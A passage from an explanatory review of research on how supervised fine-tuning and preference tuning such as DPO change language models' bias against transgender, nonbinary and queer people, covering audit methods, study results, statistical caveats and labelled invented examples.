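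Ungless and colleagues also depart from paired testing by wanting models to handle each topic appropriately, rather than treat TGNB topics exactly like other topics. It makes sense to compare refusal rates between transgender and cisgender prompts, but not to count how often cisgender characters transition. A standard for such topics has to come from elsewhere, and respondents did not fully agree on one. Of 104 people, 59 wanted transition to be the explicit focus of fewer than half of the stories about transgender characters, while five wanted it in more than half. They disagreed more widely about slurs.

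Ungless and colleagues tried out part of T3 on five models with 972 creative-writing prompts. They used Google's Gemini Pro, one of the five models, to label the replies, and human annotators checked only about 2 per cent of the labels. All the models except Claude Sonnet focused more often on negative experiences of gender when the prompt named a TGNB identity. The researchers call this trial a "toy example".

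A workshop by Queer in AI, an organisation of queer researchers, went beyond outputs altogether. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, a paper published in November, describe how 16 queer conference participants examined four types of system:

- a therapy chatbot for queer youth;
- a free chatbot that targets advertising using what people confide in it;
- a filter that removes sexually explicit images;
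- the work of people who label hateful text for moderation systems.

Each group had 30 minutes and a worksheet that listed four kinds of harm. "Content" covers what a system produces or removes, "conduct" the behaviour it encourages, "contact" the relationships it creates or cuts off, and "contract" the terms on which people use it or work on it. The groups looked for each kind at every stage from the original idea to the final evaluation.

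In all four cases, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The therapy group, for example, feared that transcripts from a profession with little diversity would carry over old ideas of queerness as an illness. They also pointed out that a flawed chatbot might still be better than nothing for someone with no safe access to a therapist. Testing a model with WinoQueer would not reveal either concern or show that an advertiser can learn who is gay.

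The workshop is weaker evidence about how common these harms are. Participants discussed descriptions of systems, not actual products, and most had a background in AI. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have led the groups to similar conclusions. They also had no technical audit of the same systems, so they could not show that the workshop found anything an audit would have missed.

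### What developers have tested

For their 2025 study, Ovalle and colleagues read the public documentation of 15 leading model families on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Red teaming was the most common way to look for bias, but some developers described it in much more detail than others. Three families had no documented bias evaluation, and others reported only tests of truthfulness, which don't compare groups.

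The public benchmarks that compared groups all covered men and women. They included Winogender and WinoBias, which test for stereotypes about occupations; BOLD, which examines open-ended text; and Discrim-Eval, which poses hypothetical decisions about people.

| Benchmark | Families reporting it | TGNB people included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *BBQ* | 5 | Transgender men and women |
| Discrim-Eval | 3 | "Non-binary" as a single category |
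| Winogender and WinoBias | 1 | None |
| BOLD | 1 | None |

Developers documented a bias check on preference data held out from training for only the three Claude families. Such a check matters because testing a model's answers can't show whether the preference signal itself favours one group. Developers did not report using WinoQueer or TANGO for any of the 15 families.

Developers may have run tests that they did not publish. The survey also covers models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which newer generations have replaced, so it is evidence of what companies disclosed in the past, not of what they test in late 2026. A system card that reports only "gender bias" would not show whether the model was tested for bias against queer people. Readers need to know which identities the test covered, how many prompts it used for each, and the results for each.

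### How a score can mislead

A biased classifier can make a fair model look biased. Suppose that a model writes about transgender and cisgender people, and 20 per cent of its texts about each group are negative. The classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of the negative texts in each group, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other texts about cisgender people and 10 per cent of those about transgender people. It will therefore label 22 per cent of the texts about cisgender people as negative and 26 per cent of those about transgender people, a four-point gap caused entirely by the classifier.

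A toxicity classifier could plausibly misjudge text that contains identity words, since the classifiers trained by Goyal and colleagues treated these words differently depending on who had rated the training comments. An auditor can test a classifier on harmless sentences that differ only in the identity word. The auditor can also have queer raters label a random sample of texts from each group without seeing the classifier's verdict. The sample needs to include texts the classifier did not flag, because checking only flagged texts would not show what it missed.

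Artificial templates are another source of error. WinoQueer includes the sentence "Jessica is straight and just a porn category", which few people would write, so a model may give it a low probability because of its odd wording. Morch and Braun add that "cisgender" and "heterosexual" probably appear mostly in texts already sensitive to queer issues, which makes them unusual substitutes for "transgender" and "gay". Beuk and Spanakis cite research on gender bias in English models which found that results depended heavily on the choice of templates and did not reliably predict bias in actual tasks.

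Stereotypes also change, so a test from 2023 can't include an accusation that became common in 2026, and it may keep penalising models for a phrase people have stopped using. Participants in the T3 workshops expected to need another discussion within a year because TGNB people's language changes quickly. Public test sentences can also end up in training data, and a model trained on them may learn to avoid those exact phrases.

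Finally, small differences require large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

texts per group. If 23 per cent of texts about one group are negative and 20 per cent of those about the other, $n$ is about 3,000. For 30 per cent against 20 per cent, about 300 are enough.

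The standard error formula assumes independent texts, but template tests reuse the same material thousands of times. Morch and Braun report a standard error of 0.27 points for a typical overall score on translated WinoQueer, calculated as if every pair were independent. If all pairs with the same stereotype gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 182, the number of stereotypes, and the standard error would be about 3.7 points. The real uncertainty lies between the two. Adding new stereotypes reduces it much more than adding names to the existing ones.

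### An audit of each training stage

An auditor can find out whether preference tuning caused a bias by combining the tests above with Ovalle and colleagues' four-version design in the following sequence.

1. **Define the harm with the people affected.** A group of TGNB teenagers and adults might decide that the main risk is a model that treats being nonbinary as a tragedy. They should write down what counts before seeing any results.
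2. **Collect the versions.** The design needs the base model, the SFT model and a preference-tuned version of each, preferably from several random seeds.
3. **Give every version the same sentence beginnings.** Questions such as the sixteen-year-old's belong in a separate test that leaves out the base model.
4. **Check the classifier at each stage.** Tuning changes a model's style, and a classifier that works on a base model's forum-like text may misread a chatbot's sympathetic paragraphs. Queer raters should label samples from every stage and group.
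5. **Generate enough text.** Detecting a change in the gap between groups takes more data than detecting the gap. If the gap grows from zero to three points, with rates near 20 per cent, each group needs about 5,700 independent texts at each stage.
6. **Report each group's rate as well as the gap.** Otherwise a smaller gap could mean that the model has become worse for the comparison group.

The last step can change the conclusion, as these invented results show.

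| Version | Negative texts, TGNB | Negative texts, men and women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| SFT | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| SFT and preference tuning | 15% | 3% | 12 points |

Preference tuning made this model less negative about everyone, but it helped men and women much more than TGNB people. A TGNB user would see fewer hostile texts than before but would still be worse off relative to other users. The tuning looks successful if only the 15 per cent is reported and harmful if only the 12 points are.

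If the gap grows at the last stage, the auditor can look for the cause in the preference data, for example by scoring paired answers with the reward model or the tuned model's implicit reward. A stronger test is to replace the preference pairs that mention TGNB people with pairs judged by TGNB annotators, then repeat the tuning. If the extra gap disappears in several runs, the original pairs are the likely cause. If it remains, the next places to look are the other preference pairs and the SFT model from which tuning began.

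## What DPO does to bias against transgender and nonbinary people

Only one study has followed bias against TGNB people through each stage of tuning. *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, which Ovalle and colleagues presented at a fairness conference in June 2025, compared 16 models. It tested two sizes of Llama and two of Pythia, an open research family, each in four versions that differed only in their tuning. DPO alone usually made the models' treatment of TGNB people slightly less unequal. SFT followed by DPO usually made it more unequal, and in the clearest case nearly all of the increase appeared before DPO began.

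The models had 2.8 to 13 billion parameters and completed the 90,000 TANGO prompts. The gap in regard is the percentage of texts about TGNB people that are negative minus the same percentage for texts about people described as a girl, woman, boy or man.

### How each stage changed the gap

The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the largest Llama and the smallest Pythia.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
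| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |

SFT followed by DPO more than tripled the gap in Llama 13B, from 3.86 to 13.06 points. SFT added 8.42 points and DPO only 0.78. Someone who compared only the base and final models would probably have attributed the increase to DPO.

In Pythia 2.8B, full tuning left the gap unchanged. DPO alone cut it by 3.83 points, but DPO after SFT changed it by only 0.15 points. In both models, DPO had a much larger effect without SFT than after it, although that larger effect was helpful in Pythia and harmful in the other model.

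DPO alone narrowed the gap in three of the four sizes and widened it in Llama 13B. The narrowing in Llama 7B hardly counts, because it was only 0.18 points and the confidence intervals overlap. SFT followed by DPO widened the gap in every size except Pythia 2.8B. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because if each gap were equally likely to widen or narrow, at least three of the four would widen 31 per cent of the time. The difference between the two tuned versions is more consistent, with a wider gap after SFT and DPO than after DPO alone in all four sizes. That would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

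Each number also comes from a single training run, and the confidence intervals don't cover variation between random seeds. Differences of a point or less could easily disappear on a second run. The jump of more than 8 points in Llama 13B is harder to dismiss, but it would still need repeated runs to confirm it.

The two base models in the table differ by 10.87 points, but they differ by 2.30 after SFT, 1.42 after DPO alone and 1.67 after both. This fits poorly with the study's title, which says that the root shapes the fruit. If the base model shaped the result in that way, the model that started with a small gap should have ended with a much smaller one than the other. That similar tuning brought two very different models to nearly the same place suggests that the tuning data strongly influenced the final gap, at least for these two models. That influence would also explain why the same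 treatment looks harmful in Llama 13B, which had little bias of this kind to begin with, and harmless in Pythia 2.8B, which had a lot.

Without each group's own rate, these gaps don't show whether texts about TGNB people got worse or texts about everyone else got better. Also, only four common words represent all men and women, while the TGNB terms include rare ones that the models may have seen in only a few kinds of text. The ambiguous openings in which someone "came out as a man" probably make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

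### The implicit-reward test

The regard gap shows what a model writes but not what DPO rewarded, so Ovalle and colleagues developed a second test that uses the implicit reward.

1. Take a pair of sentences from WinoQueer that make the same accusation, one about a TGNB or queer group and one about a majority group.
2. Compute the probability of each sentence under the tuned model and under its reference model, the one from which DPO started.
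3. For each sentence, take the logarithm of the tuned probability divided by the reference probability.
4. Count the pairs in which the sentence about the TGNB or queer group has the higher result.

As a formula, with $s_i^{T}$ for the sentence about the TGNB or queer group in pair $i$ and $s_i^{M}$ for the one about the majority group,

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i^{T})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i^{T})} > \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i^{M})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i^{M})}\right]$$

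where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The implicit reward also contains the factor $\beta$, but this multiplies both sides and so can't change which is larger. If DPO treated the two groups alike, the rate would be about 50 per cent.

The share of pairs in which DPO favoured the accusation against the TGNB or queer group ranged from 50.7 per cent, which is close to chance, to 91.5 per cent. The formula compares changes in probability, not the probabilities themselves, so these rates don't show that DPO taught all of these models to prefer stigma about TGNB people.

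Three invented cases show the difference. The numbers are the relative probabilities of the two accusations, with the one against the TGNB group first.

| Case | Reference model | Tuned model | Log ratios | Counts as selecting stigma? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 and 1 | 4 and 0.25 | −0.69 and −1.39 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 | −1.39 and −0.69 | No |
| 3 | 1 and 8 | 1 and 4 | 0 and −0.69 | Yes |

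In case 1, tuning made both accusations less likely but reduced the one against the majority group more. The model therefore counts as selecting stigma, even though it is now half as likely to produce the accusation against the TGNB group. In case 2, the model passes the test even though it still gives the accusation against the TGNB group four times the probability of the other. In case 3, it fails even though it gives the accusation against the majority group four times the probability of the other. The selection rate measures the direction in which DPO moved the model, but not where the model ended up or how far it moved, so a shift of 1 per cent counts as much as a tenfold one.

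Subtracting the reference model's log-probability reduces the word-frequency effect that Beuk and Spanakis warn about. A rare word such as "genderfluid" lowers a sentence's probability in both the tuned and reference models, so much of the effect cancels out.

But tuning can also change how likely an identity word is. If DPO makes a model more likely to mention nonbinary people in any context, including friendly ones, every sentence containing "nonbinary" may gain probability relative to its counterpart, and the model will appear to favor stigmatizing statements. A control with harmless statements would help. If sentences like "Nonbinary people are tall" are more probable than their "cisgender" counterparts as often as the accusations are, the model has learned to use the word more, not to associate nonbinary people with the insult.

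The label "TGNB" is also broader in this test than in the first one. It includes sentences about "LGBTQ" and "queer" people in general, so a high selection rate may partly concern gay, lesbian and bisexual people. This makes the test relevant to more people but harder to compare directly with the regard gap.

### Why the two measures disagree

In three of the four model sizes, adding supervised fine-tuning before DPO lowered the selection rate, which indicates less bias against transgender and nonbinary people, but widened the regard gap, which indicates more.

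The reference model explains much of this conflict. For a model that went through SFT first, the reference is the SFT model, so the implicit reward measures only what changed after SFT. In Llama 13B, the test would leave out the 8.42 points that SFT added to the gap and examine only the step that added 0.78. A lower selection rate means only that DPO favoured the accusations against TGNB people in fewer pairs when it started from the SFT model. The chatbot could still be worse if the harm came during SFT.

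This can't explain the results for DPO alone, where both measures start from the same base model. Here the gap narrowed in three model sizes, yet no selection rate was below 50 per cent. The most likely reason is that the two tests use different text. The first samples what a model writes after "Alex came out as genderfluid and", while the second scores prewritten accusations that the model might produce once in many millions of attempts. DPO could make everyday descriptions of TGNB people kinder and still shift the relative odds of two very rare insults in the wrong direction.

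Neither test uses text that closely resembles the answers in the preference pairs, so the results may not predict how a tuned model responds to a teenager who asks for advice about coming out.

The regard gap is more relevant to chatbot users, because they read a model's text and not its log ratios. The implicit-reward test is better for finding out what a particular round of DPO pushed a model towards. Developers could use it for this before releasing a model, provided they also ran the control sentences and looked at the size of each shift.

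### Did the preferred answers teach the bias?

Ovalle and colleagues searched three public preference datasets for TGNB terms and found very few:

| Dataset | Source of the judgments | TGNB terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | Votes on Reddit comments | 1,043 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic | 250 |
| OASST | Volunteers | 12 |

HH-RLHF contains more than 150,000 comparisons, so even if each of the 250 terms appeared in a different comparison, fewer than one in 600 would mention a TGNB identity. A model trained on these data with SFT or DPO could not learn much about how TGNB people want it to write about them.

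Ovalle and colleagues suggest an untested explanation for the harmful effect of SFT. SFT teaches a model to imitate the preferred answers, but an annotator who has to choose between two offensive answers will pick the milder one. SFT then trains the model on that answer as if it were good, without showing it the worse alternative.

The mathematics of the two methods makes the idea plausible. SFT raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the log-probability of the preferred answer, whatever that answer contains. For each pair, a DPO step moves the model in the direction

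$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the change to the model's parameters that would raise each log-probability fastest. Suppose that a user asks for jokes about a transgender colleague. The rejected answer contains three cruel jokes, and the preferred answer contains one of the same jokes and a half-hearted apology. SFT makes both the joke and the apology more likely. In DPO, the joke appears in both terms and its effect roughly cancels, which leaves a push towards the apology and away from the other two jokes.

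There is good evidence that such pairs are common. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF by reading about 4,200 answers that crowdworkers had preferred as the less harmful of two. They judged only 11.8 per cent acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful because the model had complied with the request or expressed harmful opinions about a minority. The harmlessness comparisons make up about 27 per cent of the dataset, so at this rate their harmful answers would account for roughly 12 per cent of all preferred answers in it.

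However, most of those answers have nothing to do with gender, since the crowdworkers also asked about theft, drugs, pranks and privacy. If each of the 250 TGNB terms in HH-RLHF came from a separate harmlessness comparison, and the preferred answers were harmful at the average rate, about 109 conversations that mention a TGNB identity would have a harmful preferred answer. That is a small number to add 8 points to a model's gap. A model might instead learn a general pattern of contemptuous language from insults aimed at other groups and apply it to TGNB people, in which case the number of TGNB terms would matter less.

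Pythia 2.8B's gap barely moved after SFT, so harmful preferred answers can't be enough to widen the gap in every model. They might widen it only if the model's earlier text about TGNB people was more considerate than those answers, which is true of Llama 13B but not of Pythia 2.8B.

A study of gender bias between men and women shows that counting words in training data is an unreliable way to find the source of a bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write stories about workers without specifying their gender. After SFT, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times those of the base model. Word counts in the SFT data don't explain this shift. The data contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations in the study were associated with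 men. If counts can't explain a bias involving words as common as "she" and "he", counting a few hundred TGNB terms is unlikely to show where bias against TGNB people comes from.

The kind of text may matter more than the number of insults. In many of the Reddit forums in SHP, people seek advice about legal, medical or workplace problems. A model that imitates these forums might learn to associate transgender people with trouble, and continue "Alex came out as genderfluid and" with Alex losing a job or quarrelling with family. The regard classifier could mark even a sympathetic account of these events as negative. This is also a conjecture, but unlike the first explanation, it predicts that the gap would remain if developers removed every cruel answer and kept the advice threads.

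Researchers could separate the two by training the same base model with SFT on three sets of answers: all the preferred ones, only those that reviewers find acceptable, and all except those that mention TGNB people. If harmful answers caused the problem, the second set should give the smallest gap. If the third set gives as large a gap as the first, the model must be learning its treatment of TGNB people from answers that don't mention them.

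### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer models. The study's Llama and Pythia models date from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots of late 2026. Ovalle and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results don't cover RLHF with a separate reward model. Three later studies examine parts of the same process, but none reports a separate result for TGNB people.

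The closest study is *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025), which applied DPO to Llama 3 8B with and without SFT beforehand. It measured how strongly the model associated personality traits with African American English and with Standard American English, using tweets with the same meaning in both. A trait's association score is the average log ratio of its probabilities after the two versions of each tweet. DPO on the HH-RLHF data shifted these scores by an average of 0.175 without SFT and 0.053 with it, which changes the ratio by 19 and 5 per cent. When the prompts named racial groups instead, the average shifts were −0.365 and −0.032, or reductions of 31 and 3 per cent.

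Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases, making them harder for later tuning to change. This matches the two models in the first table, where DPO moved the gap by 5.62 and 3.83 points when applied to the base model but by less than a point when applied after SFT. Barnhart and colleagues used general instructions and answers for SFT, not the preferred responses from preference pairs, so SFT can make a model's biases resistant to change without teaching it the milder of two insults. SFT also increased bias in Llama 13B, but their study gives no reason to expect that effect.

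They also tried RLOO, a form of RLHF in which the model writes several answers and a reward model scores them. The model's associations with the two dialects followed the same general pattern as under DPO. This is the closest available evidence that the choice between DPO and RLHF may not matter much, but it concerns race and dialect and comes from a single reward model.

Gadhia and colleagues also used a regard classifier, as Ovalle and colleagues did, but on a much newer model, OLMo 3. When the prompt stated that a worker was a woman, the model's regard for her was 1.10 standard deviations below the base model's after SFT, 1.49 below after DPO, and 1.40 below after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Regard for men fell more than regard for women. Some of the initial drop may come from the prompts, because the tuned versions were told to describe the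 worker's challenges, while the base model only had to continue a story. All the tuned versions received the same instruction, so this difference doesn't explain the further drop from SFT to DPO.

In this study too, SFT produced most of the change. Gadhia and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bhatia and colleagues, that SFT caused the main shifts in the human values a model expresses and preference tuning added comparatively little. This agreement makes it more credible that SFT caused most of the change in Llama 13B. It doesn't show that SFT harms TGNB people in current models, since men were the less favoured group in OLMo 3 after tuning.

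Yahia and colleagues found even less change in the older OLMo 2. They used CrowS-Pairs, a paired test of stereotypes in which a score of 50 per cent is balanced. The scores below are for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | All stereotypes | Gender | Sexual orientation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SFT | 58.8% | 61.3% | 43.0% |
| After SFT | 59.1% | 64.7% | 40.9% |
| After DPO | 59.9% | 65.9% | 41.9% |

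Only 93 pairs concern sexual orientation, so the rise of about one point at DPO amounts to a single pair. On this evidence, tuning hardly affects stereotypes about gay and lesbian people. The gender score rose by 11 pairs out of 320 at SFT and by another four at DPO. But the test uses prewritten sentences, so a tuned model could score the same as before and still write more stories in which a transgender character suffers.

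Researchers could run a replication without access to a company's private models, because the developers of OLMo 3 have released the versions from each stage along with the training data. TANGO's prompts would work on all of them. OLMo 3 would also allow a test that Llama and Pythia didn't, modelled on Nguyen's comparison for harmlessness. One version was trained on preference pairs that ranked chat answers, and another on pairs that ranked reasoning. If the gap for TGNB people changed only in the chat version, the content of the pairs would be the likely cause. If it changed equally in both, researchers would have to look at what the two pipelines share.

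## Whether tuning removes stereotypes, hides them or moves them to other groups

Tuning might remove a stereotype from a model, or only stop the model from stating it when asked directly. For example, a chatbot that rejects an insult about transgender people may still write every transgender character as a liar. Tuning might also reduce bias against one group while increasing it against another. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would have to ask direct and indirect questions about several groups, before and after tuning. Nobody appears to have done all of this for queer people. The nearest evidence comes from research on race and from an experiment on gender that also measured effects on queer people.

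### Direct and indirect questions about race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's base Llama 3 70B with the version Meta tuned for chat. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is more related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". The implicit prompts listed the two objects and told the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once.

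| Type of prompt | Base model | Tuned model | Unbiased result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | About 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | About 50% |

After tuning, the model rarely agreed with the stereotype but followed it far more often in the word task. Part of that rise could come from the tuned model following instructions better. A base model that follows them only partly gives scattered answers, which pull its score towards 50 per cent and partly hide any leaning. The comparison also covers all of Meta's tuning, so it can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT.

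Sun and colleagues propose instead that the tuned model tends to read "black" and "white" as colours when the context leaves the meaning open, so its learned caution about race is not triggered. The model's answers fit this explanation. When told to treat the words purely as colours, it scored 93.6 per cent, almost the same as before. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the score fell to 38.5 per cent, slightly against the stereotype.

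To look for the same pattern inside a model, the researchers used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's internal activity at the words "black" and "white" from an association prompt into a second prompt, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much more the copied activity raised the probability of "colour" than that of "race". In the tuned model, the difference was 0.188 for the ambiguous words, nearly identical to the 0.189 when the prompt specified colours. With names it was −0.345, a strong shift towards race. In the base model, the ambiguous words gave −0.022, so both meanings remained about equally available.

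The researchers also tried to make the tuned 8B model represent "black" and "white" as races. Inserting internal activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered its implicit score from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Fine-tuning it on 431 examples in which the words clearly referred to race lowered the score to 42.4 per cent. The insertion result is easier to interpret, because the fine-tuning examples included statements about racial disparities and may have directly taught the model to avoid the stereotype.

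However, the 8B model is poorly suited to testing the explanation. The larger model's results were surprising because it tended to reject the explicit stereotypes, but the 8B model agreed with 61.1 per cent of them even after Meta's tuning.

Whether a score of 91.4 per cent measures racial bias is also debatable. English has long associated black with grief and menace, and a model that treats "black" as a colour may be following that usage. Sun and colleagues count that association as bias because a reader could reasonably take it as racial. But the stereotype disappeared when names made race clear, so the results don't show that tuning made the model more biased against people identified as Black.

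### What models choose when they don't refuse

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an audit released in April, tested seven newer models from four companies. In one task, two people from different groups arrive at a community feast, and the model must name, in one word, the only one who may sit with the village elders. The researchers consider refusal the ideal response, but on average the models refused 16.1 per cent of such decision prompts. When they chose, they picked the person the stereotype favours 98 per cent of the time.

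Refusal therefore kept some biased choices from users but left the rest as stereotyped as they could be. The 98 per cent figure covers only the replies the researchers could score, between 136 and 1,361 per model out of 2,478 prompts. Refusals alone would have left far more replies to score.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models avoid stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones. Their averages show this pattern in only three of the seven models. The other four, including both versions of Grok, followed stereotypes more on the explicit tasks. For two of the models, the table gives the share of scored answers that followed the stereotype.

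| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit: choose between two people | 91% | 100% |
| Explicit: judge which of two sentences is more plausible | 16% | 70% |
| Implicit: complete a sentence about a person | 87% | 57% |
| Implicit: pick the group that fits a description | 99% | 100% |
| Implicit: assign two people to two jobs | 48% | 7% |

A single average for either model would hide most of this variation. Some tasks also measure knowledge of stereotypes, not just reliance on them. In the job task, the model is told to go by "common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer may just be a correct report of what people think.

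The audit can't establish that tuning redirected the bias, because it compares seven finished models from different companies and includes no pre-tuning version of any of them. Kumar and colleagues treat Grok's rare refusals and high scores as signs of weaker alignment, but Grok also differs from the other models in its pretraining and design.

The results suggest that stereotypes could survive tuning in positive descriptions, which models refuse less often. For gender, models refused 3.7 per cent of prompts that asked which group fitted a negative description and 0.3 per cent of those that asked about a positive one. A model might decline to call a nonbinary applicant unreliable but still choose men when asked who is "respected". This example is a guess, because the study gives one gender score that combines trans men, trans women and nonbinary people with other men and women. It has no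 category for sexual orientation.

### Training on men and women, testing on everyone else

Bias spillover is a change in how a model treats one group when developers try to reduce bias against another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) looked for it in three small open models already tuned for chat: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained the models further with DPO on 3,847 BBQ questions about men and women, turning each question into two preference pairs that ranked the correct answer above one of the wrong ones. They kept BBQ's 864 questions about transgender people out of the training set and tested the models on them separately.

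Overall accuracy rose for every group in all three models, but results were mixed on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown". Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in every model, by 11.0 points in Mistral, 14.3 in Llama and 2.4 in Qwen. Accuracy on those about sexual orientation fell significantly only in Llama, from 73.4 to 67.7 per cent. Llama also became less accurate on those about disability.

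The counts for Llama's questions on sexual orientation explain how the overall score could improve:

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | 317 of 432 | 292 of 431 | −5.6 points |
| With enough information | 358 of 416 | 426 of 432 | +12.6 points |
| All | 675 of 848 | 718 of 863 | +3.6 points |

The totals differ slightly because the model sometimes gave no valid answer. It lost 25 correct answers on ambiguous questions and gained 68 on the others, so the combined score rose. Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but in a true Simpson's paradox scores on both kinds of question would have moved in the opposite direction from the total. A developer who reported only the last row would still miss the loss on ambiguous questions.

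After tuning, Llama named a person in answer to 139 of the ambiguous questions, up from 115. The increase matters because each of these answers is a guess about a person without evidence.

Accuracy doesn't show whom the model blamed, though. For example, if 75 of the 115 earlier guesses and 80 of the 139 later ones followed the stereotype, the usual BBQ bias score would fall from 0.08 to 0.05 even though the model had become less accurate. Because the study reports only accuracy, it shows that Llama guessed more often about sexual orientation but doesn't establish that it became more hostile to gay people.

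Transgender people fared better. The table gives accuracy before and after the extra tuning, using the figures in the study's appendices.

| Model and questions | Sexual orientation | Transgender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, ambiguous | 92.4% → 92.3% | 89.0% → 93.5% |
| Mistral, enough information | 47.8% → 80.9% | 56.2% → 79.6% |
| Llama, ambiguous | 73.4% → 67.7% | 66.4% → 70.4% |
| Llama, enough information | 86.1% → 98.6% | 78.0% → 97.0% |
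| Qwen, ambiguous | 94.4% → 94.2% | 96.3% → 97.0% |
| Qwen, enough information | 85.0% → 92.4% | 70.4% → 73.6% |

Two of the published starting values for Qwen on ambiguous questions are misprints. The corrected values used here come from subtracting Qwen's other results from its totals, and they reduce its apparent gain for transgender people from 13.7 points to 0.7. Only Mistral's gain on ambiguous questions about transgender people was statistically significant. No model got worse on either kind of question.

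Training on questions about men and women may have helped with questions about transgender people because both concern gender. That would not explain why Llama also gained 11.6 points on ambiguous questions about race. The gain doesn't fit a general readiness to name someone either, so the study does not establish why some groups benefited and others lost.

Llama's result on sexual orientation may be due to chance. Testing nine untargeted groups in three models meant 27 tests on ambiguous questions, and at the usual threshold one or two would look significant even if nothing had changed. The p-value of 0.003 would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The fall for physical appearance is more convincing because it occurred in all three models.

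Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about BBQ's format. A control model tuned on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject, such as geography, would help. If its accuracy on questions about sexual orientation also fell, the cause would be the format rather than the attempt to reduce gender bias.

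### From race to queer identities

A model's result for Black people does not predict how it treats gay people, even on the same test. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight chat models lists of positive and negative words to assign to two groups. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model follows the stereotype. The models averaged 0.71 on the test with "black" and "white". The supplement reports an average of −0.12 for sexual orientation, so the models tended to give the positive words to gay people.

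That average counts three Llama 2 chat models as zero because they refused the test. The five that answered averaged −0.19, and one version of Claude 3 reached −0.64. In a separate test of decisions, the models again favoured gay candidates, the opposite of what hidden hostility to gay people would produce. Tuning may have overcorrected, but the study has no base models for comparison.

Results for transgender people are less favourable. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, gave seven models a similar test in English and Spanish, with words drawn from prejudices that they had listed in consultation with transgender people. They scored each category of words as

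$$\text{bias} = \frac{N_t}{N_t+P_t} + \frac{P_c}{N_c+P_c} - 1$$

where $N$ and $P$ count the negative and positive words that the model assigned to "transgender" ($t$) or "cisgender" ($c$). If a model gives "transgender" four negative words and one positive one, and "cisgender" the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Most scores were positive, with consistent bias in words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. The same models showed no bias when the researchers asked about it directly.

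This resembles the contrast between direct and indirect questions about race, but the explanation proposed for race doesn't fit here. "Transgender" has no second everyday meaning, as "black" does, that could keep a model from recognising that the word refers to people. Either models learned less caution about transgender people than about race, or a word-sorting task fails to trigger that caution for some other reason.

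"Queer" and "straight" are ambiguous in the same way as "black" and "white", since "queer" can also mean odd and "straight" can also mean honest. A tuned model might associate "queer" with "suspicious" because of the second meaning, and a queer reader could still take the result as an insult. Researchers could test this by repeating the activation-patching experiment with "queer" and "straight" in a base model and its tuned version. They would also need to repeat the test of "transgender" and "cisgender" on both versions. Hirsch and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't tell whether tuning created the negative associations, strengthened them or failed to remove them.

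### Whether hidden associations matter to users

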